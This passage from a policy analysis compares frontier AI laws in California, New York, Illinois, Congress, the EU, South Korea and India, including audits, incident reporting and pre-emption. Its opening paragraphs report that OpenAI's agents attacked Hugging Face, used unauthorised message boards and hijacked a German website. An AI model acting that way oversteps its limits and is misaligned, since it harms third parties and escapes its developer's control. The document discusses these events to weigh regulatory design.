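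SB 53 also singles out the largest models, so this objection can't explain what changed between the two bills. The main change was how much each bill required of companies. OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, and eight Californian members of Congress wrote to Newsom calling its concerns "hypothetical". The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, made the same complaint about the lighter SB 53, saying it would make developers prepare for hypothetical risks instead of addressing demonstrable harms.

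After the attack on Hugging Face, Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered it. He was running for Congress and had an interest in saying so, but he is probably right about reporting. For an event to count as an incident under the bill's final text, a model had to act on its own in a way no user had requested, or a developer's controls had to fail critically. The event also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed whether the attack met that last condition, but it couldn't have avoided reporting just because no one was injured.

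Reporting only the July attack on Hugging Face would have given the state just a few days' extra notice, because OpenAI announced its role soon after discovering it. But OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and Mission Local cites a Reuters report that agents also hijacked a German website that month. If OpenAI had reported either event within 72 hours of learning of it, officials might have had weeks to ask questions before the July attack, though it is unclear when the company learned of them.

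SB 1047 might not have prevented the problem. A shutdown switch helps only after someone notices a problem, and Hugging Face noticed this one before OpenAI did. The bill's annual audits would have started in 2026, so the first might well have come after July. Nathan Calvin of Encode claims more modestly that California could already have started working out mandatory audits and a duty to prevent losses of control. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the veto delayed state AI policy by about two years.

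Two of the eight members of Congress, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing the bill. Most of the others declined to comment or didn't reply. Khanna prefers federal regulation by an AI safety institute with authority over reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. He blames that method for the attack. His objection is about who should regulate, so it doesn't contradict Wiener's claim about what the bill covered. It would be stronger if Congress had passed a law in the two years after the veto.

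### New York and Illinois

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, largely follows California's SB 53 and does not require audits. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, although Koonin lists it among the laws already in effect. Unlike California's law, it assigns oversight to a dedicated office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which has long experience examining banks and insurers but not AI developers.

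Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires independent audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the state's disclosure and whistleblower requirements begin in January 2027, and its safety framework and audit requirements begin in January 2028. The extra year gives auditors time to hire people and agree on methods.

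By then, the large developers will have followed frameworks under California's law for two years, so auditors should have a record to examine even though Illinois's own framework and audit duties start together. Illinois can require audits, the harder duty, from the start partly because California required frameworks first.

Illinois's stated aim was a national standard driven by the states. Legislators estimate that California, New York and Illinois account for roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), and Davis Wright Tremaine expects developers to apply the three laws' shared rules nationwide. Virginia's law, by contrast, requires nothing of companies. It directs state officials to study whether licensed private auditors would work, which is about as much as a state with no AI staff could do well.

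### Several duties in one federal bill

The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law. The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have imposed most of the duties discussed so far at once. It would have required large developers to have safety frameworks and licensed auditors, and all frontier developers to report on each new model and on critical safety incidents. It would also have protected whistleblowers, including contractors, whom California's law leaves out.

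The draft authorised $100 million a year for three years, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, although Congress would still have had to appropriate the funds. The main duties and the ban on state rules about how companies develop AI models would both have expired after three years. An expiry date forces Congress to look at the results, but audits might not have begun until a year after enactment. At two audits a year, Congress might have seen only about four reports on each company before deciding whether to renew.

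Most of the opposition concerned pre-emption. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it, according to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said the draft would turn today's floor for state laws into a federal ceiling (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called federal pre-emption a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

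The sponsors then split the draft. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven bills containing most of it cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. The frontier safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which pleased some critics of the draft. King quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who had considered the draft harmful on balance, calling the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

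The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives sets out this order:

| Time after enactment | What must happen |
|---|---|
| 180 days | The government issues rules on frameworks, auditor licences and significant changes to models, and opens a channel for incident reports |
| One year | Large developers register, publish frameworks and hire compliance auditors |
| One year after the first suitable licence | The very largest developers hire licensed auditors to judge whether their safeguards are adequate |

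This sequence is sensible on paper because rules come before frameworks and licences come before the hardest audits. But the bill authorises no money for the office that must write the rules. The office could raise the computing threshold for coverage but not lower it, which would keep its workload small but might leave a dangerous model trained with less computation uncovered. King, who supports the bill, wants Congress to let the office lower the threshold too.

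The FRONTIER Act's pre-emption is narrower than the draft's, covering only transparency, auditing and incident reporting about catastrophic risk, but it has no expiry date. King reads it as blocking new state laws, while the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says it is aimed at statutes such as those in California, New York and Illinois. If the clause overrode existing state laws on the day of enactment, California could no longer enforce its framework duty, and the federal one might not apply for another year. Developers might also have no working channel for mandatory incident reports for up to 180 days. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement begins.

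### After the November 2026 election

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal law. It would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

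A federal floor would suit a government that wants to start small. The federal government could adopt the duties its staff can manage, and states could add more, as Illinois did with audits. But developers might then face different rules in different states, which Obernolte has wanted to avoid.

Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. A bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January lapses and has to be reintroduced. The Democrats will then hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. That is short of the 60 votes most bills need in the Senate and of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Trump's June order relied on voluntary testing and ruled out a mandatory licence, so Trahan will probably need Republican votes even for a Democratic bill.

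### The case against mandatory federal rules

Koonin gives three reasons to doubt that governments can control AI development. Inspectors can count uranium centrifuges, but from outside, a data centre that trains a dangerous model looks much like one that forecasts the weather. Countries keep agreements when they give up little by complying, but restraint on AI would mean giving up military advantages. AI also helps doctors, farmers and teachers, so voters won't support limits for long. He adds that a developer who disliked American rules could move abroad or publish its model's weights, and that the rules wouldn't reach thousands of developers elsewhere.

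These points are strong objections to a scheme that tries to stop dangerous models from existing anywhere, but weaker objections to a duty to publish a safety framework or report an incident. A frontier developer can't easily move large data centres, and it wants American customers wherever it is based. The AI Office's letters to Chinese companies show that a regulator can at least question foreign developers that sell in its market. The number of distant developers matters less while a handful of companies build the most capable models, but it matters more as freely available models catch up.

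Koonin accepts some mandatory rules. He would require developers to document their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to open these records to a government body, which could demand changes before a problem becomes a public crisis. He warns that such duties can become "compliance theater". His programme starts with roughly the same requirements as California's law, but would give the government confidential access to far more detail.

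Some opponents of the federal bills want mandatory rules but would leave them to the states. Their argument is strongest while Congress offers weak duties in exchange for permanent pre-emption, and Trahan's proposed floor would make it much weaker.

### South Korea and India

South Korea introduced duties before penalties. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with AI, label some generated content, and manage the risks of very large models and of systems used in sensitive fields. The science ministry promised to impose no fines for at least a year while it advised companies on how to comply.

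The EU's model duties also applied for a year without fines, but the AI Act set the date when that year ended. Korea's grace period is "at least a year," which gives companies some reason to expect an extension and wait to comply. The maximum fine of 30 million won, about $20,000, is too small to matter to a frontier developer even after the grace period. For such a company, the useful parts of the arrangement are the ministry's advice and whatever the ministry learns by giving it. A small Korean company benefits more, since it can correct a mistake before being fined.

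India postponed all new binding duties. The *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which its electronics ministry published in November 2025, recommend relying on existing laws for now. The government would first set up a coordinating group, an expert committee and a safety institute, and encourage companies to make voluntary commitments. Common standards, supervised trials and a working system for recording AI incidents would follow. New laws would come last, if the evidence shows a need for them.

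India has come closer than the other governments to hiring staff before creating the duty. Its approach avoids the European problem of rules that apply before the standards exist. But an institute with no legal powers can examine only what companies choose to share, so India could reach the last stage without the evidence it needs to write a law. Requiring short incident reports in the first stage would reduce that risk and take few officials to administer.

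### Comparing the orders

| Government | Order | Answer to limited capacity | Results by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Bans, model duties, enforcement powers, high-risk rules | Spread out the dates and postponed rules that lacked standards | Letters to about 30 companies, then further questions to two |
| California | Disclosure, incident reports and whistleblower protection together | Left out audits | Hugging Face attack not reportable; state sued under older laws |
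| New York | Much the same as California | Left out audits and created a dedicated office | Duties due in January 2027 |
| Illinois | Disclosure, then frameworks and audits a year later | Relies on private auditors | Duties due from January 2027 |
| US Congress | Most duties within about a year | Would rely on private auditors | No law |
| South Korea | Duties first, fines later | At least a year of advice | Fines not due before January 2027 |
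| India | Institutions, then standards, then possibly laws | Relies on existing laws and voluntary commitments | No results to compare yet |

Some of these differences follow from judgements about capacity. Illinois gave auditors an extra year, and the FRONTIER Act's timetable for its hardest audits begins only when a licensed auditor can take on a client. The EU's postponement of the high-risk rules also reflects limited capacity, because the missing standards were a real obstacle.

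California's law omits audits mostly for political reasons. Wiener dropped them to get a bill that Newsom would sign, and Newsom's published objection to SB 1047 was about which models it covered, not a shortage of auditors. Illinois required audits less than a year after Newsom signed SB 53. The auditing profession had grown a little in between, but not enough to explain the difference between the two laws.

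Pre-emption is also political because it settles who may regulate. The evidence on how requirements interact doesn't show that a federal duty works better when states can't add to it. Trahan proposed the change after an election, not after a new finding. Politics may also explain why Congress began with disclosure and audits. Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already support these measures. Their support is a good reason to expect the measures to pass, but it doesn't show that they would prevent more harm than the alternatives.

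Trade policy could affect the EU's next step. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Most companies with the most capable models are American. If the AI Office is slow to open its first formal investigation, outsiders will struggle to tell whether it lacked the staff to analyse the replies or wanted to avoid a trade dispute.
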